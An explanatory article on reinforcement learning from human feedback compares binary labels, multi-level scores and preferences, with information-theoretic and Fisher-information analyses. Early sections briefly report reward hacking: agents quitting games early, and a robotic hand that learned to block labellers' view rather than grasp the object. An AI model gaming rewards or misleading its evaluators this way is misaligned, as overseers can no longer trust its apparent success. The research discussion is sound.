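# Binary and multi-level human feedback in reinforcement learning

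## What kinds of judgement can a person give a learning system?

Methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback train robots, simulated agents and language models using people's judgements of how these systems behave. A judgement can have two values, such as success or failure, or it can place an attempt on a scale of several levels. Human judgements are slow and expensive compared with the rest of training, so the choice of scale matters. It limits how much each judgement can convey and affects how hard the judgement is to make.

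### What a reward is for

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot arm, acts in an environment. At each step it observes the current state and takes an action according to its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. A complete attempt at a task is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. The reward is the only part of this procedure that represents the task, so if it omits something the designer cares about, training does not steer the policy toward it.

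For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of this failure, known as reward hacking, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

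The designer of a book-stacking robot might reward it for the height of the topmost book. The robot can then earn the full reward by holding one book in the air. Anyone watching would see that this is not a stack, and methods based on human feedback rely on that ability to recognise good behaviour without a formula for it.

Training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to judge all of it in place of a reward function. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people about a small sample of the agent's behaviour and fitted a reward model to the answers. A reward model is a function, in their case a neural network, that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. The agent trained on the predictions while new judgements kept correcting the model. Labellers watched clips of one to two seconds, took three to five seconds per question, and saw less than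 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the simulated robots, labellers answered 700 questions, which would take 35 to 58 minutes at that pace.

A reward model learns its labellers' errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand whose labellers saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the labellers could not tell the difference.

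### Levels and comparisons

Anyone who collects judgements has to decide how many values a judgement can take, and whether the labeller judges one item on its own (absolute feedback) or compares two. People often confuse these decisions, partly because "binary" can describe both a thumbs up and a choice between two clips. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. It treats "choice set size" and "target relation" as separate dimensions, and any value of one can be combined with any value of the other.

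| | Two values | More than two values |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Binary label: did the robot's attempt succeed? | Multi-level score: a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good" |
| Two items | Pairwise preference: which of two clips is better? | Graded preference: a slider for how much better one item is |

All four exist in the literature. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues on learning rewards from success labels on outcomes. Casper and colleagues give the five-step scale as an example of a Likert scale, familiar from questionnaires, and report that Wilde and colleagues built the slider. Christiano and colleagues used pairwise preferences, but their labellers could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

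Suppose the robot has to stack four books and makes five attempts. One labeller judges the attempts in all four ways. Scores run from 0 to 4, and the labeller compares each attempt with the one in the row above.

| Attempt | What happens | Binary label | Score | Pairwise preference | Graded preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The gripper misses the first book | Failure | 0 | – | – |
| B | Two books stacked, the third falls on the floor | Failure | 1 | B over A | B slightly better |
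| C | All four stacked, but the pile topples when the gripper lets go | Failure | 2 | C over B | C slightly better |
| D | The pile stands, crooked | Success | 3 | D over C | D significantly better |
| E | The pile stands, edges flush | Success | 4 | E over D | E slightly better |

The binary label groups the near miss C with A, in which the robot never touched a book. The score separates all five attempts but spaces them evenly, although the labeller sees a bigger difference between C and D than between D and E. Only the graded preferences record this.

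Pairwise preferences can rank a robot's attempts, but they do not show which attempts succeeded. Five failed attempts of differing quality could produce the same ranking as a set that includes successes. An absolute judgement measures an attempt against a standard, which cannot be derived from comparisons among the attempts, however many are made.

But that standard can change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, rating every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it took the same passable route for every group. People who had watched a bad dog rated its first step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched a passable dog and −10.8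 from those who had watched a good one. Only the first group differed reliably from the others. These people were teaching step by step rather than grading finished episodes, so the result does not measure how far episode scores drift. Kaufmann and colleagues nonetheless conclude more generally that people giving absolute feedback implicitly use the agent's current behaviour as a baseline. For example, a person might give a crooked pile a 3 in the robot's first week and a 1 once neat piles are routine.

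The dog study comes from a line of research in which a trainer's evaluations steer the agent while it acts. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2009) learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans; MacGlashan and colleagues) treats the feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current policy, and changes the policy directly. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour and proved that a variant which learns episode by episode converges.

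### From preferences to a reward

A pairwise preference contains no number, yet the agent needs one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each trajectory has a latent quality, a number that nobody observes directly, and that a labeller's choices reflect it with noise. If R(τ) is the reward model's estimate of that quality for trajectory τ, then the probability that the labeller prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

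$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

This is the two-option case of a softmax model, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its rating. Suppose the reward model rates the neat pile E at 3 and the crooked pile D at 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers E is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks E and 1.31 if the labeller picks D, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

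The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This reflects the fact that comparisons supply no standard. Christiano and colleagues fitted the model to short clips and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. That assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from exceeding 0.95.

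The strength of a preference affects the fit only through how consistently labellers choose one option over the other. If they choose E over D 73 times in 100, the best-fitting reward gap is about 1. If they choose E every time, as they might well do for a pile that is only slightly neater, the gap keeps growing unless other data or an explicit penalty on extreme values limits it. A small improvement that everyone notices can therefore end up with a larger reward than a big one that labellers often miss.

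Despite this, the formula is still widely used. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) states it for the returns of whole trajectories, and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) adapts it to language models that write out their reasoning before judging an answer.

A reward model can be fitted directly to absolute scores. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this with ratings from 1 to 10, minimising the squared difference between each rating and the model's predicted return. They computed the ratings from a known reward function by dividing the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, so the ratings were more consistent than we should expect from a person.

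### Richness against efficiency

Casper and colleagues argue that human feedback involves a fundamental trade-off between richness and efficiency, meaning one that no form of reinforcement learning from human feedback could remove entirely. They illustrate the problem with plain comparisons using two options. Option X is always worth 1 to the labeller. Option Y is worth 10, but the labeller recognises this in only 40% of cases and values it at 0 in the rest. Scores would average 1 for X and 4 for Y. In comparisons, however, X wins 60% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit would give it the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an agent trained on the comparisons would learn to choose X. In general, they argue, comparisons favour behaviour with a high median value over behaviour with a high average.

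Scores would avoid that error if people could give them reliably. According to Casper and colleagues, people often do not know how to put a number on success. Scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, different labellers use the numbers differently, and the order of the items biases the result. A short Likert scale makes feedback easier to collect, but the ranking a system learns from it can be the reverse of the true one when common modelling assumptions fail. The slider for graded preferences captures how strong a preference is, but it requires a more elaborate model of each labeller.

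Sorting attempts into fixed categories takes little effort, but the labels are inaccurate when the categories don't fit. If the robot builds a perfect pile but tears a cover on the way, a labeller who can choose only "success" or "failure" has to misreport either the pile or the damage, and the label doesn't show which.

The 2024 framework of Metz and colleagues describes feedback by seven qualities. Expressiveness is how well the format lets people communicate what they intend, and ease is how little time and mental effort it takes. Precision is consistency over repeated measurements. One direct test of it is self-agreement, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label a second time. Informativeness is how much a judgement helps improve the reward model. Unbiasedness is freedom from systematic skew, such as people's tendency to give more positive than negative ratings.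 The last two are independence from context and definiteness, which is high when the system has information about how uncertain a judgement is.

Metz and colleagues suggest that feedback may be more precise when there are fewer options, because the options are easier to tell apart, and that preferences may therefore vary less than scores. They expect this but do not test it experimentally. They also say that how expressive the feedback should be depends on the task. Simple feedback can suit a closed goal, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while an open goal, such as writing a story, benefits from richer feedback. Book stacking combines the two, since the pile must stand but how neat it should be is an open question.

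A comparison of binary labels with finer scales therefore has to weigh expressiveness, effort and information loss. Expressiveness is the range of differences and goals a scale can represent. Effort covers the labeller's time and concentration, including whether finer scales tire people or make them less consistent. Information loss is how much information about latent quality a coarse label discards, measured in bits or in the extra labels needed to reach the same accuracy. In the robot example, recording A, B and C as the same failure loses the differences between them.

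## How much information does a yes/no label lose?

Bits measure how far a label narrows down the possibilities, while the number of extra labels needed for equal accuracy is closer to how much feedback a designer must collect. The two measures can differ a lot. A five-level score can hold more than twice as many bits as a binary label, but in a standard statistical model it replaces only about one and a half binary labels.

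### Bits per label

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone gives it. If a label has K possible values with probabilities p₀ to p_{K−1}, its entropy in bits is

$$H(L) = -\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a label with K possible values is highest when all values are equally likely, and it then equals log₂(K) bits. One label can therefore convey at most 1 bit with two levels, 2.32 bits with five and 3.32 bits with ten. A pairwise preference also has two possible values, so it too can convey at most 1 bit. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu et al., 2024) gives this "single bit" as one reason why learning from preferences can take so many comparisons.

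Suppose someone picks one of the book-stacking robot's five attempts at random. The score identifies the attempt exactly, so it conveys all 2.32 bits of information about which one was picked. The label "failure" leaves three candidates and "success" leaves two. The remaining uncertainty averages 1.35 bits, so the binary label conveys 0.97 bits.

That example assumes a labeller who never makes mistakes. Mutual information counts only the part of a label that depends on the quality of the attempt. For latent quality Q and label L,

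$$I(Q;L) = H(L) - H(L \mid Q)$$

The last term measures the noise, which is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the latent quality. For example, a labeller might use a ten-level scale but distinguish only five levels of quality, and toss a coin to choose between two neighbouring scores. If all ten scores are equally common, their entropy is 3.32 bits, but one of those bits comes from the coin. The mutual information is therefore 2.32 bits, the same as for a five-level scale without errors.

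Self-agreement gives a rough estimate of the noise in binary labels. Suppose a person who sees the same attempt twice repeats the yes/no label 76.3% of the time, the rate in one human study. Assume that each label is wrong with probability ε, that errors are independent, and that they are as common for good attempts as for bad ones. The two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.763$$

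This gives an error rate of about 14%. If half the attempts are good, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Noise accounts for 0.58 bits of that, which leaves 0.42 bits of information about the attempt.

The true figure could be lower. If the camera angle hides a torn cover, the labeller will probably miss it both times, and the repeated mistake will count as self-agreement. Collecting more labels on the same attempt also helps less than we might expect. A majority vote among three labels at 0.42 bit each is still wrong about 5% of the time and conveys 0.71 bit, compared with the labels' sum of 1.27 bits.

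Binary labels also convey less information when one answer is much more common than the other. If 10% of attempts succeed, even an error-free label has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. At a success rate of 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

### Extra labels for the same accuracy

A count of bits doesn't take the order of the levels into account. Confusing a 3 with a 4 can lose as many bits as confusing a 0 with a 4, although the second mistake distorts an estimate of quality far more. Fisher information is more useful here because it measures how accurately a number can be estimated from the labels.

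Suppose people's impressions of the robot follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean might be the latent quality of one attempt judged by many people, or the average quality of one policy's attempts. If people could report their impressions exactly, the average of n reports would estimate μ with variance σ²/n. Each report would have Fisher information 1/σ² about μ. Fisher information measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to small changes in μ. With many labels, the variance of the best estimate is close to one divided by the total Fisher information, so if each label has half the information, it takes about twice as many labels to estimate μ equally precisely.

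A labeller with a K-level scale reports only the interval that contains the impression. Let level i run from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁, in standard deviations from the mean, with the lowest level starting at −∞ and the highest ending at +∞. Its probability is pᵢ = Φ(aᵢ₊₁) − Φ(aᵢ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. When μ rises, the bell curve moves to the right and pᵢ changes at the rate [φ(aᵢ) − φ(aᵢ₊₁)]/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The label's Fisher information is the sum over levels of this rate squared, divided by pᵢ. Dividing the sum by 1/σ² gives the share of information that the label keeps:

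$$\text{share kept} = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{[\varphi(a_i) - \varphi(a_{i+1})]^2}{p_i}$$

For a binary label with its threshold at the mean, each level has probability 0.5 and φ(0) is 0.399. The share is therefore 2 × 0.399²/0.5, or about 0.64 (exactly 2/π).

With more levels, we have to find the thresholds that keep the most information. The average impression within level i is [φ(aᵢ) − φ(aᵢ₊₁)]/pᵢ, in standard deviations from μ. The share of information kept is therefore the variance between levels, out of a total variance of 1. The rest is the variance within levels, which equals the squared error from replacing every impression with the average for its level. Engineers try to minimise the same error when they convert analogue signals to digital ones. In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) calculated the smallest possible error for a normal signal as 0.3634 with two levels,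 0.1902 with three and 0.07994 with five. Subtracting each error from 1 gives the share of Fisher information kept.

Statisticians arrived at the same problem separately. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. Eubank (1982) showed in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that Cox's problem also amounts to minimising squared error within groups.

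| Levels | Ceiling in bits | Share of Fisher information kept | Labels that match 100 exact impressions | Binary labels that match one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 157 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 123 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 113 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.92 | 109 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 0.96 | 105 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.98 | 102 | 1.53 |

Adding a third level increases the share of Fisher information a label keeps by slightly more than adding the next seven levels together. Going from five levels to ten raises the most information a label can carry by one bit, but adds only 0.06 to that share. Most of the extra bits describe the noise in each impression more finely, and averaging over many labels removes that noise anyway.

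People don't have to place the thresholds perfectly to get close to these figures. Max also calculated the best scales with evenly spaced levels, and a five-level scale of this kind keeps 0.918 of the information, compared with 0.920 for the best possible five-level scale.

The calculation assumes that we know the thresholds and σ. If we know the thresholds but not σ, binary labels also can't determine a policy's average. A success rate of 84% could come from a policy whose average is far above the threshold but whose attempts vary a lot, or from a very consistent policy whose average is only just above it. Three levels are enough to tell these apart, because two known thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, the average and σ.

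### A badly placed threshold

The 0.64 for a binary label also assumes a threshold at the mean, where half the attempts succeed. For a threshold c standard deviations from the mean, with success probability p, the label keeps a share φ(c)²/[p(1 − p)] of the information. This share falls to 0.44 at one standard deviation and to 0.13 at two.

Designers often can't avoid this, because the task determines where the threshold is. If success means a finished pile of books and an untrained robot nearly always drops the first or second book, nearly every label will be "failure". The table compares binary labels with the best five-level scale when the binary threshold and the whole scale are too demanding by the same amount.

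| Threshold, or middle of the scale, above the mean | Binary success rate | Share kept, binary | Share kept, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.13 | 0.56 |

In the last row, one five-level score is worth about 4.2 binary labels. This is because the lowest threshold of the five-level scale is still only about 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the score still distinguishes a dropped first book from two books stacked. The main advantage of a finer scale may therefore be that at least one of its thresholds is likely to be near the robot's current ability. A binary label has only one threshold, which may be far from that ability for most of training.

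The formula is symmetric, so binary labels carry as little information when the robot nearly always succeeds as when it nearly always fails. Once it succeeds reliably, the designer may care about neatness, which a success label cannot record.

A designer could instead move the binary threshold, for example by counting two stacked books as a success in the first week. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog suggests that trainers may do something similar without being asked. Moving the threshold would keep the labels informative, but a reward model that treats early and late successes alike would learn the wrong standard.

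### The break-even price of a finer label

If labelling time is the limit, the best scale is the one that gives the most information per hour. With well-placed thresholds, a five-level score keeps 1.445 times as much information as a binary label, so it is the better choice if it takes less than 1.445 times as long. Even an infinitely fine scale would be better than a binary label only if it took less than 1.57 times as long, because a binary label already keeps 64% of the information in an exact impression.

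The time per label includes watching the attempt. If an attempt lasts 30 seconds and a yes/no decision takes another 2, the five-level score breaks even at 46 seconds in total, which leaves 16 seconds for the decision, eight times as long as the binary one. For a two-second clip with a two-second yes/no decision, it breaks even at 5.8 seconds, which leaves 3.8 seconds for the decision, less than twice as long. Finer scores are therefore easier to justify for long episodes. They are also easier to justify when robot time costs more than labeller time, because a better label provides more information from each attempt.

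Statisticians have long accepted less detailed data when it is cheaper to collect. *Quick powerful tests with grouped data* points out that a test on grouped data can be preferable to the most efficient test if grouping makes each observation much cheaper, and that a two-stage procedure combining both tests sometimes does better. A labelling project could similarly collect quick yes/no labels on most attempts and detailed scores on a few.

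Besides taking longer to answer, a finer question may make people less consistent, and the added noise can cancel the gain in information. Fisher information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so a five-level scale loses its advantage if it raises the standard deviation of people's impressions by about 20%. If the threshold is one standard deviation from the mean, however, the break-even ratio rises from 1.445 to about 1.9, because the binary label loses more information from the misplacement.

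### Merging levels and asking a coarser question

Anyone who has five-level scores can turn them into binary labels, for example by counting 3 and 4 as success. A result known as the data-processing inequality guarantees that this never adds information. If the coarse label depends only on the fine one, then

$$I(Q; L_{\text{coarse}}) \leq I(Q; L_{\text{fine}})$$

The same holds for Fisher information. Merging levels loses no information only if the merged levels differ just by noise. The labeller who tosses a coin between neighbouring scores meets this condition, because merging each pair of scores would discard only the coin toss.

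The inequality limits how much information labels contain, but a training method may not use all of it. White and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped, on ratings that a program computed from the true reward, with evenly spaced thresholds. They used 1,000 queries for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, and averaged the results over ten runs. More rating levels improved Walker's performance, but Quadruped did better with two or three levels than with more. An evenly spaced scale with four or six levels includes the threshold of the two-level scale, so the finer rating of any clip contained at least as much information. The drop in Quadruped's performance must have come from how the method chose clips or learned from the ratings. White and colleagues suspect that the placement of the thresholds caused it.

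The inequality also assumes that the coarse label is made by merging levels of the fine one. A person who answers a yes/no question directly may judge differently from someone who gives a score that a program later reduces to yes or no. Suppose the direct answer is wrong 5% of the time and the reduced score 14% of the time. On balanced attempts, the direct answer conveys 0.71 bit and the reduced score 0.42. The full score might still convey more than the direct answer, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

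In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) describe scores from 0 to K−1 as more informative than binary labels. This must be true if people answer a yes/no question by mentally merging the levels of the longer scale into two. The paper's experiments use simulated grid worlds, so they don't show whether people do this.

### How many levels people can distinguish

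Psychologists measured how much information people convey in absolute judgements long before anyone used such judgements to train robots. In a typical experiment, listeners hear one tone at a time and say which of several known tones it is. The experimenter then calculates the mutual information between the tones and the answers. George Miller reviewed the early results in 1956.

Listeners never confused two or three tones that differed in pitch, and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose to 14, the information in the tones rose to 3.8 bits, but the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. Across the single qualities Miller considered, the limits ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 bits, with a mean of 2.6,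 or about 6.5 distinct levels.

In one experiment, giving people more possible answers did not increase the information they conveyed. They judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could choose only from the positions the experimenters used. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits per judgment. If the same applies to robot trajectories, replacing a ten-point scale with a hundred-point one would add hardly any information.

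Listeners conveyed more information when they judged several qualities at once, although each judgement became less precise. They conveyed 3.1 bits when they judged pitch and loudness together, which is more than for either alone but less than the 4.8 bits for the two added together. When tones varied in six qualities and listeners rated each quality, they conveyed 7.2 bits. In another experiment, listeners made only a two-way choice on each of eight qualities and conveyed almost as much, 6.9 bits. This suggests that separate yes/no questions about whether the pile stands, whether its edges line up and whether the covers are intact could convey more than a single overall score with more levels.

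These experiments used simple stimuli with correct answers, whereas a robot trajectory has many features, and people may disagree about which matter. The limits are therefore only a rough guide to how finely people can score an attempt. Still, both the limits and the Fisher calculation suggest that most of the benefit of extra levels comes below about seven.

### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

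Recent work on language models counts bits over whole training runs. An episode here is usually one complete answer, including the model's written reasoning, and its length is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The label often comes from a program that checks the final answer rather than from a person, but a yes/no label carries at most one bit either way.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict every token of an example text. Supervised learning provides some information at each token, while common reinforcement learning methods provide a roughly constant amount per episode. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers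 to each, so at one bit per answer, the labels supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits by the same count.

If the labels carry so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On the mathematics problems, the smallest version, which added about 3 million trainable parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as training the whole model. This result is consistent with the low bit count, but it does not measure how many bits the model learned.

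One bit per episode is also the maximum. In the mathematics experiment, error-free labels would supply at most about 150,000 bits if the model solved 10% of its problems, and fewer than 26,000 if it solved 1%. Some training methods compare several answers to the same problem, and with these the model learns nothing from a group whose labels are all the same.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works for language models when one reward, often binary, may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 could store about 3 bits for each token of its training text. That estimate relies on rough figures for the model's size and data, but it would mean that a success label after a very long answer provides less information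 than a single token of text could. The comparison does not measure how useful the information is, which matters because a success label is entirely about the task, while much of the information in a text concerns its particular wording.

In long episodes, adding levels to the label adds little information per token. A five-level score can carry at most 2.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no label, whether the episode has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Separate yes/no labels on ten steps could provide up to 10 bits, if people or programs can judge the steps.

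The number of bits a learner needs depends on how much it has to find out. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, in a world with n states and m possible actions in each, the best policy contains n log m bits about the environment, provided every policy is equally likely to be the best. The theorem concerns how the world responds to actions, but the same counting works for a person's goals. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions in each, identifying one of the possible policies takes 200 bits. An agent that knew nothing about the goal and learned about it only from labels would need at least 200 binary labels or 87 five-level ones. Real learners usually need to find out less, because they start with some idea of which policies are plausible.

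Information also cannot keep accumulating at a constant rate. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that repeatedly samples a model of the world from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model. The total information the agent gains about a target over all episodes cannot exceed the target's initial entropy. The 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero are therefore a limit on what the labels could supply, and there may have been much less left to learn.

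The same reasoning gives a limit for reward models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that a reward learned from people's choices cannot contain more information about the true reward than the number of bits needed to record those choices. Each of Christiano and colleagues' 700 questions about the simulated robots had four possible responses, so recording each answer takes two bits. The resulting reward model could contain at most 1,400 bits about what the labellers wanted, and any noise in their answers would lower that figure.

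## What goals can yes/no labels express?

Collecting more yes/no labels can make up for the information that each one loses, but it doesn't change what the labels measure. With millions of them, a designer would know almost exactly how often each of a robot's policies succeeds. Whether that is enough to pick the best policy depends on the designer's goal.

### Success rate and mean quality

Suppose the latent quality of an attempt runs from 0 to 1, and a labeller says "yes" to anything above 0.5. Policy A always reaches 0.6. Policy B reaches 1.0 in 60% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest.

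| | Success rate | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 60% | 0.72 |

An agent that maximises the rate of "yes" will prefer A however many labels it gets, and an agent that maximises average quality will prefer B. The labels also don't record how bad B's failures are. If those failures had quality 0 instead of 0.3, every label would stay the same, but B's mean would fall to 0.60, the same as A's.

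Researchers have studied both goals. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, consider an agent that receives one binary label at the end of each episode and tries to maximise its expected number of successes. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use binary labels to infer an underlying reward and then maximise the expected reward. Both assume that the probability of a "yes" is μ(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the latent quality of trajectory τ and μ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. The two goals are then

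$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\mu(R(\tau))] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

The success rate is the right goal when all successes are equally good and all failures are equally bad. For example, if a robot has to unlock a door, it doesn't matter how smoothly it turns the key. If value instead rises steadily with quality, and good attempts make up for bad ones, the right goal is mean quality. This is the case for a fruit-picking robot whose quality score is the weight of undamaged fruit.

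If the pass mark varies randomly, maximizing the pass rate can be equivalent to maximizing mean quality. In decision theory, an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities, or numerical values, that a person assigns to its possible outcomes. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that expected utility can also be read as the probability that the option beats an independent random benchmark. If the pass mark is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an attempt of quality q passes with probability q. Each policy's pass rate then equals its mean quality, which is 60% for policy A and 72% for policy B.

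A designer could approximate this by asking whether each attempt beats a randomly chosen reference attempt. But the references would have to be spread evenly over the range of quality, and checking that requires another measure of quality. If most references were poor, good and excellent attempts would pass almost equally often.

### How noise reveals degree

A labeller's inconsistency can have the same effect as a varying pass mark. A perfectly consistent labeller says "yes" to qualities of 0.6 and 1.0 every time, so the labels show only that both are above the threshold. Now suppose that the labeller's impressions vary, and that the probability of a "yes" is

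$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q - 0.5)/s}}$$

where s measures the noise. With s = 0.1, the labeller says "yes" to 12% of attempts with quality 0.3, 73% of those with quality 0.6 and 99.3% of those with quality 1.0. Anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from these rates with q = 0.5 + s ln(p/(1 − p)).

In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) studied how to recover the values in a table, such as people's ratings of films, when the only data are whether some of the entries are positive or negative. Without noise, very different tables can produce the same signs, so even a complete set of signs does not determine the values. The paper proves that with random noise of a known form, and limits on the table's complexity and the size of its values, the values can be recovered, sometimes about as accurately as from the full measurements.

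The same applies to pairwise preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that unlimited comparisons reveal how far apart two returns are if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, but only their order if there is no noise. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In the example above, someone who wrongly assumed normally distributed noise would conclude that the best attempt was 4 times as far above the threshold as the attempt of quality 0.6, when it was 5 times as far.

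Maximising the rate of "yes" directly, without inferring quality first, makes the choice of policy depend on how noisy the labeller is.

| Noise | "Yes" rate, policy A | "Yes" rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| s = 0.1 | 73% | 64% |
| s = 0.2 | 62% | 66% |

Policy B overtakes A as the noise grows, although neither policy has changed. More noise makes the rate of "yes" rise more gradually with quality, so the overall rate behaves more like average quality. A designer who infers the qualities and averages them would choose B in both noisy cases.

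Real labels make that inference harder. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer. Binary labels on a robot's attempts have the same problem if each attempt gets only one label. A reward model has to pool attempts it treats as similar, so its estimates of degree depend on whether those attempts are similar in relevant ways.

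Even knowing how often people choose one response over another can mislead us about how much better it is, because a trivial improvement may be as easy to notice as an important one. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, people would choose the correction of an obvious spelling mistake about as often as the correction of dangerous medical advice.

Far from the threshold, nearly all labels agree, so there is little noise to learn from. Du and colleagues bound the effect on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy while it learns. Their upper bound contains the factor exp(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of equal segments that each receive a yes/no label. If Hr is 10, this factor is about 148 with one label per episode and 2.7 with five. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an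 exponential factor of nearly this size. Labelling segments therefore helps a lot, but it requires more labels and assumes that the value of an episode is the sum of the values of its parts.

### The spacing of a finer scale

Multi-level scores directly record degrees of success, but averaging them requires deciding how far apart the levels are. Suppose a book-stacking robot gets 0 for no pile, 1 for a crooked pile and 2 for a neat one. A cautious policy always builds a crooked pile. A fast policy builds a neat pile in 40% of attempts and no pile in the rest. The cautious policy has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8. But if a neat pile is worth three times as much as a crooked one, the levels should be 0, 1 and 3, and the fast policy has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0.

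Elahi and colleagues make the equal-spacing assumption when they define a trajectory's reward as its expected score from 0 to K−1. Binary labels don't need this assumption, because the policy with the higher success rate has the higher average score whatever numbers stand for "no" and "yes", as long as "yes" gets the larger one. With binary labels, the designer makes the decision about value by choosing the threshold for "yes".

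If one policy reaches or exceeds each level at least as often as another, its average score is at least as high however the levels are spaced, as long as they stay in order. The first policy's average latent quality could still be lower, because a score doesn't show where within its level an attempt falls.

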